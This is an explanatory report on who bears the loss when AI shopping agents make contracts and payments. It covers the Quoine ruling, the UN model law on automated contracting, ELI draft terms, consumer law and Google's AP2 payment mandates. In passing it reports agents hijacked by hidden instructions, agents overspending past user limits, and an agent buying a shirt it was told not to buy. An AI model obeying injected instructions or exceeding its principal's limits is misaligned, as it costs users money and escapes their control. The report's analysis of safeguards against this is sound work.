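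Quoine also relied on a risk statement that it had put on its website four weeks before the trades, which said that it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine hadn't told users that it was changing the terms and the document read like a summary of risks. Even if the statement had been part of the contract, the majority thought that it covered only prices the system had produced in error, and here each program had produced the price it was designed to produce. The court also refused to read an unwritten right to cancel into the contract, because that would have contradicted its written terms.

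Quoine would probably have won if it had written a clear cancellation clause and announced it properly. Stock exchanges use such rules after a crash (see the section on the 2010 flash crash). The operator of a market for AI agents could likewise say in advance which deals it will undo and how quickly. That would be much cheaper than a trial about what a programmer was thinking. Mance accepted that better terms could have solved the problem, but noted that this is true of many situations in which courts give relief.

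B2C2 won only part of its case. The trial judge refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The judge left damages for a later hearing. The appeal judges rejected a claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust. They also left open whether the two customers could have claimed against Quoine if they had borne the loss.

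The fallback price also contributed to the mistaken trade, because it kept B2C2's software trading when its data ran out. Blycha and colleagues describe a contract clause that makes an agent stop instead. The agent buys movie tickets and must ask its principal five times a day how many to buy. If nobody answers, it buys none. A market maker may have good reasons not to stop whenever its data runs out, but most shopping agents could stop.

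### When nobody chose the output

The majority's reasoning works because a person, Boonen, chose the price. Quoine's lawyers could ask him why he had settled on the number 10. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender, but he expected the law to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose a shop's agent offers Ana's agent a $900 laptop for $9 by mistake, and her agent buys it within seconds. If the app company had told the agent to hunt for pricing errors, the majority's test would work well, since someone designed the agent to exploit mistakes. But if the company told it only to find a good price, nobody decided what it should do about a $9 laptop. Ana could then probably keep the laptop under the majority's approach, while the shop could probably cancel the sale under Mance's, because any shopper would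 have recognised the error.

In *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, Tan (2022) examines whose state of mind matters in cases like this, focusing on neural networks that keep learning after release. These networks multiply each input, such as the current price or trading volume, by a weight, and keep adjusting the weights as new data arrives. The same inputs can therefore produce different offers today and next month, and even the network's programmer may be unable to explain either offer.

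Tan treats a network that stops learning on release as deterministic, because in theory it gives the same output for the same input. Many shopping agents would count as deterministic by that definition, since most don't retrain themselves while they shop. It would be a mistake to apply the majority's test to them on that basis. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness switched off, nobody could tell from the code why the agent bought the laptop. Boonen's state of mind mattered because he had chosen how his program would respond, and a program can always give the same output for the same input without anyone having chosen that output.

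Tan expects mistaken parties to find it very hard to prove actual knowledge against a system of this kind, and worries that companies will use its unpredictability to escape the rule. Tan therefore turns to equity and asks whether courts should accept a wider range of facts as constructive knowledge and unconscionable behaviour.

### Whose knowledge could count instead

Goh Yihan advised the court as a neutral expert in *Quoine* and later became a judge. In *The Legal Implications of Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Goh (2024) suggests that courts could look to the programmer's or the user's state of mind, treat the system as the operator's legal agent, or create a new type of intention for such systems.

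Even for simple programs, there is a strong case for considering the user's intentions. Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, agrees with the result in *Quoine* but criticises the courts for focusing on the programmer. If B2C2 had bought its software ready-made, the programmer might have known nothing about how B2C2 meant to use it, and the important question would have been why B2C2 chose it. Dhanoa compares the programmer to a lawyer who drafts a contract for a client, where it would be absurd to ask only what the lawyer intended.

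The Court of Appeal partly met this criticism by including whoever runs the program in its test, which suits AI agents well. A deployer has the required knowledge if its records show its agents repeatedly buying at mistaken prices and it leaves them running for the profit. The weakness is that a deployer might prefer not to check its records. Courts already treat a deliberate refusal to see the obvious as knowledge, but a company that never reads its records may not have deliberately refused. Constructive knowledge would matter more for such a company.

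According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt*, Quoine argued that the programs were legal agents, so their "knowledge" of the price should count as their users' knowledge. The courts answered that deterministic programs were "mere machines". The argument might do better with a modern agent. Dhanoa describes a programmer whose spouse asks for a loaf of bread and adds that, if the shop has eggs, the programmer should pick up a dozen. The shop has eggs, so the programmer buys thirteen loaves. B2C2's software was similarly literal and could not recognise an absurd price. An agent built on a language model would probably understand that the spouse wanted a dozen eggs, and before buying Ana's laptop it might write in its working notes that $9 must be an error. That note would be useful evidence, although such notes don't always reflect what led to a choice. It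 is still unclear whether Ana should be treated as knowing what her agent wrote, and Goh notes that the legal scholar Vincent Ooi considered and rejected the agency approach for contracts formed by software.

Dhanoa also proposes that courts first ask who had accepted the risk. The proposal is modelled on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, which denies relief to a party that took on the risk of the mistake, for example by agreement. The *Restatement* is more generous than Singapore's common-law rule in another respect, because a mistake about a basic assumption can be enough for relief. Under this approach, however, the company that writes the terms could put most of the risk on customers who never read them.

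### Later views of the ruling

No reported decision seems to have applied the ruling to an AI agent or rejected it. In his speech *Adapting Commercial Law for the Advent of AI*, Jeyaretnam (2026), the president of the court that heard the original trial, said a similar dispute about AI agents was "just a matter of time". He described Mance as suggesting that the reasonable-trader test might suit truly autonomous systems better, because a programmer's thinking may have little to do with how a learning system later decides. But Jeyaretnam stressed that only one of the five judges had proposed this test, and that the remarks were not binding because the case concerned a deterministic program.

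English courts may not be able to follow Mance's approach. The Court of Appeal noted that English authorities doubt whether equity can set aside a contract for unilateral mistake at all. Under English law, the other party would typically have to know of the mistake, and Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* points out that with an autonomous system this knowledge has to be attributed to someone. But in British Columbia, an appeal court has held that constructive knowledge can be enough if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. The shop that sold Ana a laptop for $9 might therefore be able to cancel the sale in Vancouver but not in London.

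For England and Wales, the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) also raises the state of mind behind an AI system's actions as a problem. The law firm Wiggin reports that the Commission sees a risk of "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for what a system does. The majority in *Quoine* thought judges could adapt the existing law for now, and that any more fundamental redesign might be for legislators to make. The UN model law on automated contracting, for example, has an article on actions that a party did not expect.

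## The UN model law that attributes an automated action to its user

The judges in *Quoine* left any redesign of contract law to legislators. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts common rules for cross-border business, adopted a text that legislators can use, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. Its ten articles cover contracts that computer systems make or carry out without needing a person to step in. They apply to B2C2's simple trading program, and also to Ana's shopping agent because the definition includes systems whose output nobody can predict exactly.

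### A model for national laws

A model law is a text that each state can copy, change or enact in part. It is not a treaty, and it binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. This one is meant to bring national laws closer together. Kern's *From Code to Consent* describes the differences between national laws on declarations issued by AI as an obstacle to cross-border trade. The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all states in December 2024. UNCITRAL's official guide to the text (2025) suggests adding it to existing laws on electronic commerce, which more than 90 states had based on an earlier model law from 1996.

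No state appears to have enacted the UN model law on automated contracting yet. UNCITRAL's overview of enactments, dated 1 September, has columns for its model laws on electronic commerce, electronic signatures and other subjects, but none for automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2026). Some states are modernising their laws without it. In May 2026 the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which recognises contracts between automated systems and lets people withdraw some input errors, but adds no rule like the UN one for attributing automated actions.

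Adoption may pick up. In September 2025, the Commonwealth approved a model law on digital trade meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. In a May 2026 note, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) included the rules on attribution and unexpected actions in a draft that would combine all of UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce.

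### Whose action it is

Article 7 determines to whom an action is attributed when an automated system makes an offer, accepts one or takes some other step in a contract.

The parties' own agreement on attribution comes first. Two companies that trade regularly can agree on it in a framework contract, and a marketplace can cover it in rules that both sides accept. For example, a marketplace might require agents to sign their offers with a digital key and treat every signed offer as coming from the business that registered the key.

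Without an agreed procedure, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide describes this as the person with the strongest link to the action and lists factors that may help a court to find them:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the action itself
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- the customs of the trade and the parties' earlier dealings

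Most of these factors point to Ana, because she set the task and the budget, and the laptop was for her. The first two partly point to the app company, which deployed the agent and controlled how it bargained, and UNCITRAL gave the factors no weights. But the guide says the rule doesn't depend on who counts as the system's operator, so a court would very probably attribute the purchase to Ana. The answer might change if the app company bought laptops in its own name and resold them. If Ana was shopping for her employer, ordinary agency law would decide whether the purchase bound the employer.

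Under the same test, the offer of a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory is attributed to the shop, because the shop used its own agent to make the offer. This is true even though another company's agent wrote the memory figure.

Under the third paragraph of Article 7, nobody can disown an action solely because its outcome was unexpected. The acceptance of the "final sale" term therefore counts as Ana's, even though she never saw the term. According to the guide, users don't have to know what their system is doing from moment to moment, and their state of mind is irrelevant at this stage.

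### Why attribution is separate from liability

The last paragraph of Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other law. The article only identifies the person behind an output, so that nobody can treat the software as the party. In the guide, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality.

The false memory figure shows why the separation makes sense. Article 7 attributes the figure to the shop, and sales law then determines what the shop owes for promising 32 gigabytes and delivering 16. Likewise, Ana's acceptance of the final-sale term is attributed to her, but a court might still refuse to enforce the term.

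UNCITRAL had also tried the alternative in its 1996 model law, which combined attribution with rules on who bears the risk when somebody sends a message without permission. States have not widely enacted those provisions. UNCITRAL's secretariat suggests this may be because the provisions allocate risk, which national law already does in its own way.

During the drafting, delegates considered a rule for determining what a party knew or intended when its system acted. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment, which is close to the majority's approach in *Quoine*. They dropped the idea because national rules on intention and knowledge vary so much, and left the matter to judges. A state that enacts Article 7 alone therefore still has to settle how to determine a party's knowledge or intention, the question that divided the Singapore court in *Quoine*.

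### A slightly bad price and an absurd one

Article 8 addresses part of that problem, but it is optional, because many thought that existing law was enough. Under this article, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

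The parties can agree on a different rule. The article covers surprising results from systems that work as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders.

Suppose the laptop Ana is buying normally sells for $900, and the shop's agent sells it to her for $850 when the owner would have held out for $880. Anyone who lets an agent haggle should expect some poor bargains, so the first condition fails and the shop must deliver. If the agent sells the laptop for $9, the shop could not reasonably have expected that, and any shopper would have seen that the price was wrong, so Ana probably can't insist on delivery.

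Prices in between are harder to judge. At $450, the laptop could be clearance stock, so Ana would have little reason to suspect an error. The shop would probably fail to meet the second condition, even if its agent had never offered such a low price before.

The second condition protects people who deal honestly with someone else's faulty agent. If Ana's agent ignores her $900 limit and pays $930 for a laptop, she has to accept the deal, because the shop couldn't have known her limit. If it pays $9,000 for the same laptop, the shop should have known that she didn't expect that price. A business that hijacks her agent with hidden instructions, as some did in the tests by Bansal and colleagues, knows that she didn't expect the result.

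The first condition may become harder to meet as evidence about agents accumulates, such as the overspending that Zhu and colleagues measured. A company whose own records show an absurd sale every few weeks will struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected another. Failing to keep records wouldn't necessarily help a company, because the test is what a party could *reasonably* have expected. A court could hold a careless company to what it would have learned by checking.

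### "Should have known" when the buyer is an agent

When Ana's agent buys the $9 laptop within seconds, Ana knows nothing about it. Article 7 attributes the agent's actions to her, but the model law does not attribute to her anything the agent's working notes contain about the price. The dispute then depends on what she should have known. The guide's standard is a reasonable person "in the same situation as the party", which a court could read in at least two ways.

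If the court treats Ana's situation as one in which she had delegated the purchase and never saw the offer, a reasonable person in her place would have known nothing either, and Article 8 would give hardly any protection in deals between agents. If the court instead asks what a reasonable person looking at the offer would have known, the shop wins.

The second reading fits the rest of the model law better. UNCITRAL based the text on the principle that automation alone should not change how the law treats a deal. Under Article 10, nobody escapes the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because they used an automated system. If Ana couldn't have kept the laptop after clicking "buy" herself, she shouldn't be able to keep it just because her agent bought it.

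Courts might go further and ask what a competent agent would have detected. An agent can compare a price with hundreds of others before it buys. A spare part at a third of its usual price might look normal to a person but be an obvious error to anyone with that data. This standard would protect more sellers, but buyers with good agents would lose bargains that buyers with poor ones could keep. Neither the model law nor the guide settles whether courts should apply it.

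If courts apply Article 8 by imagining a person looking at the offer, it comes close to Mance's dissent in *Quoine*. Unlike the majority's test, it doesn't depend on what a programmer had in mind or on a motive to exploit mistakes. It also doesn't require a mistake about a term of the contract, the requirement on which Quoine's common-law argument failed. The trades in that case would probably have satisfied both of Article 8's conditions.

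Quoine might have lost even under Article 8, because the parties' agreement overrides the article and Quoine's own terms called filled orders "irreversible". The guide treats a trading platform's rules as such an agreement. Article 8 also has no equivalent of a court's power in equity to refuse relief when third parties would suffer, although other law may protect someone who has already bought the goods in good faith.

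### American rules on electronic agents

The United States has had rules on automated contracts for much longer. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and generally hold whoever employs it responsible for the results, much as Article 7 does. The drafters foresaw agents that would learn from experience, and expected courts to adapt the definition to them.

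The Act is less helpful when an agent makes a mistake. Someone who types "11 laptops" instead of "1" on a shop's website can cancel the order if the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from the goods. The shop's terms cannot take this right away. But the right covers only errors by human beings, so Ana couldn't use it if her agent ordered 11 laptops.

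Another rule does work between agents. If two companies agree on a procedure for catching errors, such as sending every order back for confirmation, and only one follows it, that company can escape the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. Without such a procedure, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the *Restatement* can allow relief if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. The shop that sold a laptop for $9 would have a good argument, but an American court would also have to decide what Ana had reason to know about a deal she never saw.

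### Draft contract terms for businesses

The European Law Institute, an independent body that researches and proposes legal reforms, is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms that would give businesses much of the model law's effect without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out a working draft dated 28 May. The institute's governing bodies have not approved it, and it doesn't cover sales to consumers.

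Each party bears the effects of what its own system does, as under Article 7. The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice among them can decide a dispute. Suppose a wholesaler and a retailer agree that their agents may trade laptops in orders of up to $100,000. The retailer gives its agent a limit of $50,000, but the agent orders $80,000 worth.

| What makes an outcome unexpected | Result for the $80,000 order |
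|---|---|
| It goes beyond the limits or purposes in the contract | Expected, because the contract allows it |
| The parties could not reasonably have expected it | Probably expected, because the contract allows orders of this size |
| It departs from the user's own settings | Unexpected, because it breaks the retailer's limit |

The definition based on the user's settings is much harder on the other party than Article 8, because it applies even if the wholesaler couldn't have known about the retailer's limit. A wholesaler that accepts this definition should at least insist on seeing the settings in advance.

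The draft also has four versions of what happens after an unexpected outcome. In the simplest, the user doesn't have to honour the deal. Another lets the user object and ask the other side to undo the deal, which is unlikely to help if the other side is profiting from it. A third requires the user to give prompt notice of rejection, but also lets the user choose to keep the deal. That choice is valuable in a fast market because the user can watch the price for a while before deciding. The fourth also requires prompt notice, and the deal stands if the user stays silent. It seems the best of the four for volatile goods because the other side soon knows whether the deal holds.

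### What consumer law adds

The model law leaves consumer protection law in place, which may matter more to Ana than anything in Articles 7 and 8. In the European Union, people who buy goods online from a business can usually withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the seller's terms can't remove that right. If Ana lived in Paris and had bought from a French shop, she could return the laptop despite the final-sale term, though she might have to pay the postage. She could also demand a repair or replacement because the laptop doesn't match its description, even if the shop was not at fault. The United States has no general right to withdraw from online purchases. A federal three-day cooling-off rule covers sales at the buyer's home and some other places, but not sales made entirely online.

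A right of withdrawal suits agents' mistakes because the buyer doesn't have to prove what went wrong or who caused it. But it excludes some purchases, including goods made to order and hotel rooms or concert tickets for a fixed date. It also applies only when the seller is a business, so it wouldn't have helped the employee in Project Deal whose agent bought a duplicate of his own snowboard from a colleague. Buyers also have to notice the problem in time. Shops have no matching right, so they still need Article 8 or the law of mistake to recover something like the $9 laptop.

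Some consumer rules fit agents less well. European sellers must give consumers certain information before a sale, and it isn't clear whether giving it to the consumer's agent is enough. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* is an interim report on whether EU consumer law is ready for such cases. In April 2025 the institute adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants, announced in *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Unlike the UN model law, these rules also cover the contract between the consumer and the company that supplies the assistant.

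### Should users bear the risk?

The main argument for holding users responsible for their agents' actions is that it gives the other party certainty. A shop that receives an acceptance from Ana's agent can't see what she told the agent or how well it follows instructions. If she could disown any deal by blaming the agent, she could keep the good deals and reject the bad ones. Shops would have to raise their prices to cover the losses, or stop dealing with agents.

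Users also decide whether to deploy an agent, what it may buy and how much it may spend. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) similarly attribute an automated decision to the operator, the party that decides to use the system.

This argument is strong for a retailer that can test, limit and replace its agents, but weaker for Ana. She can decline to use an agent, but she can't inspect the model, test it on a thousand purchases or change how it bargains. UNCITRAL concedes in the guide that people have limited control over systems that others run and may not understand technical information about them. Declining will also become less realistic if agents become the normal way to shop.

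Ana is also badly placed to absorb a loss. Suppose one purchase in a thousand goes wrong and costs the buyer $500. On any one purchase, Ana loses either nothing or $500. An app company that handles a million purchases can expect losses of about $500,000, or 50 cents per purchase, which it could add to its fee. It would also save money by improving the agent.

None of this shows that the shop should pay. An honest shop has even less control over Ana's agent than she does. It would be better to let the deal stand and give Ana a claim against the app company or the provider when their system was at fault. Article 7 is a reasonable rule between buyer and seller, but it is fair to consumers only if they can also recover their losses from the companies behind their agents.

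### What the model law leaves out

The model law gives Ana no such claim. It governs the parties to the contract and does not affect any claims a user may have against those who designed, set up or ran the system. Those claims depend on national law and the app's terms of service (see the section on California's ban on blaming the AI). UNCITRAL considered making operators responsible for ensuring their systems complied with the law, but dropped the idea as it focused more on the buyer and seller.

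It also considered a duty to disclose information and decided against it. According to the guide, such a duty might have covered details such as who deployed a system, its operating logs and any malfunctions. Article 9 only preserves disclosure duties that exist in other laws.

Article 7 attributes an offer to whoever used the selling agent, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reveal who that was, which is a serious omission. Ana could have a good claim against a seller she can't find. Even if she finds the seller, the logs that would show what happened may belong to a third company, and the model law gives neither Ana nor the seller a right to see them.

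## Signed payment records: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules for producing the records Ana would need in a dispute, during the purchase. The UN model law doesn't require anyone to keep these records. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Work on the specification is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its passwordless sign-in standards.

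Each record, called a mandate, carries a digital signature, which is a code the signer computes from the document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from hijacking agents with hidden instructions. The designers therefore treat every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker. Deterministic code, not a language model, must show the mandates to the user and check them.

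### The mandates and their signers

The current version, 0.2, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the user's wallet (the service that holds the card details), the card network and the shop's payment processor. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed mandate commits to one basket at one price. Older descriptions use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" from the first version.

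| Record | Signer | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The shop | The basket, the price and any other terms the shop includes |
| Open checkout mandate | The user, or the deployer after the user approves | Acceptable shops, products and quantities |
| Open payment mandate | The user, or the deployer after the user approves | Limits on the amount, dates, payees and cards |
| Closed checkout mandate | The same if the user is present, the agent if not | The shop's signed checkout |
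| Closed payment mandate | The same if the user is present, the agent if not | The payee, the exact amount and the card |
| Receipts | The shop and the payment processor | Whether the order and the payment succeeded |

Both closed mandates also contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes. The hash stops a thief from attaching Ana's payment to someone else's checkout.

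The deployer's signature is weaker evidence than the user's. In one version of the system, Ana signs with a credential on her phone, issued by an outside party such as her bank. In the other, the app company shows her the mandate, obtains her approval and signs with its own key. The signature then proves only that the app company vouched for her approval. That may satisfy a shop, but it proves little if Ana's dispute is with the app company. AP2 also allows one company to fill every role in a transaction.

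### Ana's purchase, with and without her

If Ana is present when her agent pays, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agents settle on $880, and the shop sends a signed checkout.
2. Ana's phone shows her the laptop, the price and the card, and she approves with her fingerprint.
3. Her phone or the app company signs the two closed mandates.
4. Her wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a token, a substitute card number for this purchase.
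5. Her agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the basket matches the one it signed.
6. The payment processor checks the payment mandate and takes the $880. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If Ana wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she has to approve its limits beforehand. The agent first tells her what it thinks she wants. The standard limits on goods are lists of product numbers, so "a laptop for at most $900" is too vague. Her agent could propose six suitable laptops for her to approve, or she could sign a mandate that restricts only the price and the shops. The mandate should expire as soon as the task allows. The example in the documentation lasts an hour.

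Later the agent finds a laptop and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop and the wallet also receive the open mandates and compare the purchase with Ana's limits. If the agent tries to pay $930, the wallet has to refuse. The agents that overspent in the study by Zhu and colleagues lacked this simple safeguard. The $900 limit is in the payment mandate, so the shop's agent normally doesn't need to see it, although Ana's agent could still reveal it while bargaining.

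No standard limit covers memory, quality or the right to return goods. Companies can define new limits, and any program that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as violated. If Ana's mandate ruled out final sales and the shop's software didn't recognise that rule, the shop could not complete the sale on the agent's signature alone, but it could ask Ana to approve the basket herself. This is inconvenient for Ana, but much safer than ignoring the rule.

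The protocol protects less well against repeated purchases. A hijacked agent might use one $900 mandate to buy two laptops from different shops. The app's own code is supposed to prevent this. The specification permits wallets and card networks to reject the duplicate but doesn't require them to.

### What an investigator could prove

Suppose the agent bought the laptop while Ana was away. With the mandates and receipts, an investigator could prove:

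- the limits that Ana, or the app company on her behalf, had signed
- the basket and the terms that the shop had signed
- that Ana's agent accepted that basket, and not a different one
- the amount, the card, the payee and whether the payment succeeded

If the signed basket lists "32 GB", the shop can't quietly correct its listing afterwards. But the specification doesn't define what the basket must contain. The documentation's sample checkout for a pair of sneakers includes the product's name, price and return policy but no further description. If the shop's checkout gave only a model name, the mandates wouldn't show how much memory the shop had promised.

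The mandates also wouldn't show why the agent accepted a final sale, which offers it passed over or what the two agents wrote to each other. They wouldn't identify the description service whose agent invented the figure, because the shop signed the basket as its own. They give the shop's name and perhaps a website, which may not be enough to find the company behind it. The protocol leaves it to other systems to determine which agents to trust (see the section on proposals to register, insure or hold accountable the agents themselves).

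Even Ana's own instructions may be missing from the record, because her agent turns her request into limits and the mandate holds only those limits. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) recommends that the agent's provider also keep the original request, so that an investigator can compare the two. If Ana had asked for a laptop she could return and the agent left out the return requirement, the comparison would reveal the mistake. Ana could also have noticed it when she approved the limits.

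Someone also has to keep the records. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lists who may be able to supply each mandate in a dispute, but doesn't specify how long they must keep it or how anyone can retrieve it. It also doesn't yet cover chains of buying agents, in which one shopping agent delegates to another.

According to Luitel, the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

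### Permission to spend and responsibility for a bad choice

Even complete records would not settle who pays for a poor decision. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The agent stays within its budget, and every company delivers what it sold. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," Wagman writes. A signature can't show that the agent understood the family's wishes or that nobody was paying it to favour a certain hotel.

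The designers say a dispute needs evidence first, and that the mandates can provide it and so help payment networks work out rules on liability. They expect a card network to compare a customer's complaint with what the customer signed. If attackers manipulate an agent into making a bad purchase, the designers rely on the limits to cap the loss.

They are right that evidence has to come first, because a signed limit makes it possible to tell a family that ruled out nonrefundable flights from one that changed its mind. But the choice of what to record also affects who can win a dispute. Price limits are easy to record and check, so a customer can prove that an agent broke one. A preference for a hotel near the beach is harder to express, and a customer whose agent ignored it may have no proof. The cap on losses isn't very comforting either, since Ana could still lose the whole $900 budget.

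Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". She also wants a rule set in advance for who bears the loss, and suggests looking for the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When chip cards arrived, the card industry similarly assigned certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side hadn't adopted the chip, which gave both sides a reason to upgrade.

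The app company could probably have taken the cheapest precaution against Ana's final-sale term, by programming every agent to stop and ask. For the wrong memory figure, the shop or the description service could have done so. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the protocols will agree on such a rule, since each would rather somebody else bear the loss.

### Who pays for a disputed purchase now

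When a customer disputes a card payment, the bank that issued the card can reverse it through the card network in a process called a chargeback. The money usually comes from the shop, although the shop can contest the claim with evidence. The usual grounds for a chargeback are fraud, goods that never arrived or don't match their description, and processing errors.

American law adds some minimum rights. A credit card customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and can dispute a charge for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, Regulation E, limit the loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days of noticing. The loss can be much larger if the customer waits. Visa and Mastercard usually waive the $50 under their own policies.

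These rights depend heavily on the word "unauthorised", which fits agents badly. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. Ana gave her agent access, and she has a laptop, although not the one she wanted. Software isn't a "person" under the regulation, so a bank could argue that she made the payment herself. Treating the agent like a human helper wouldn't protect her either. Under the official commentary, a customer who gives a relative or co-worker a card and permission to use it is fully liable even if that person spends more than allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

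| What happened | Unauthorised? | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used Ana's card number | Yes | The bank or the shop |
| Her agent paid $930 despite her $900 limit | Probably not | Ana, unless a company had to enforce the limit |
| The laptop has 16 gigabytes, not 32 | No | The shop, because the goods don't match the description |
| Her agent accepted a final sale and she dislikes the laptop | No | Ana |

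Luitel describes a harder case, in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has a valid charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer accepted an access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier. Mandates would help a great deal here, because a shop that follows the protocol can't complete a sale without a checkout mandate, and this user never signed one.

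Visa has said that it will handle agents' purchases under essentially its normal rules. The American Bazaar reports that Forestell, a Visa executive, reduced this to two questions: whether the customer really meant to buy, and whether the shop processed the sale correctly. Forestell added that the approach might change if both had done everything right but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing the data it collects in the hope of preventing such cases. In Ana's purchase, her own agent is in the middle, and Forestell didn't say who would pay for its mistakes.

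OpenAI also relies on the existing rules. In November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, which lets its agents pay without seeing the user's card details. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that users keep their card's protections "for eligible disputes". Constantin (2026) gives a defective item as one example in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, and shops still handle returns. A user would have a much weaker claim over a working laptop that the agent chose badly.

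No American regulator appears to have decided in 2026 who pays when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions. Luitel notes that the first stage of this work covers agents inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for later.

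In the meantime, a person or a company has to bear the loss, because American courts can't order software to pay damages. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports this from an analysis by the firm Gamma Law. Ana's money has already gone, so the loss will usually stay with her unless she can show that one of the companies broke a duty to her.

### Does a human approval step help?

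For now, most companies avoid the problem by asking the user to approve purchases. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expects people to approve most of their agents' purchases at first. ChatGPT Wallet requires a check such as Face ID for each purchase and keeps a record of what the user approved. Chandler Fang, founder of the payments start-up T54, told Fortune (2026) that the financial system currently has to pass all liability back to a human.

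An approval gives the bank a person to hold to the deal. Whether it is fair to blame that person depends on what the screen showed. If it said "final sale, no returns" in large type and Ana tapped "approve", she made the choice and should bear the result. But according to Constantin, users of ChatGPT Wallet review the items, the total and the card, and they could easily miss a return policy that isn't part of that review. An approval screen would not have helped with the memory, because the screen would have repeated the shop's false figure. Her fingerprint would then serve mainly as evidence against her, making her the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

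There seems to be no published study of how carefully people check purchases by AI agents, so the evidence comes from similar decisions. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) that only one or two in 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. A short summary on a phone is much easier to read than a licence, so more people would surely read it. They might still misjudge what they read, as the participants in Project Deal had trouble judging their results.

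People also let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many had probably switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Programmers can often undo a bad change, but a shopper who interrupts after the agent has paid for a final sale is too late to stop the purchase.

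Ana would have good reason to stop reading. Suppose one purchase in 200 has a problem that she would spot by reading carefully, and each problem costs her $40. Reading then saves her an average of 20 cents per purchase. If she makes 20 purchases a week and spends a minute reading for each, she saves $4 a week for 20 minutes of reading. Most people would start tapping "approve" without looking, and the company's records would look the same as before.

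Companies expect this too. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Forestell describes an agent that asks, after its user has approved a thousand purchases, "Do you want me to just not check?" OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman welcomes the change, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase only speeds up checkout.

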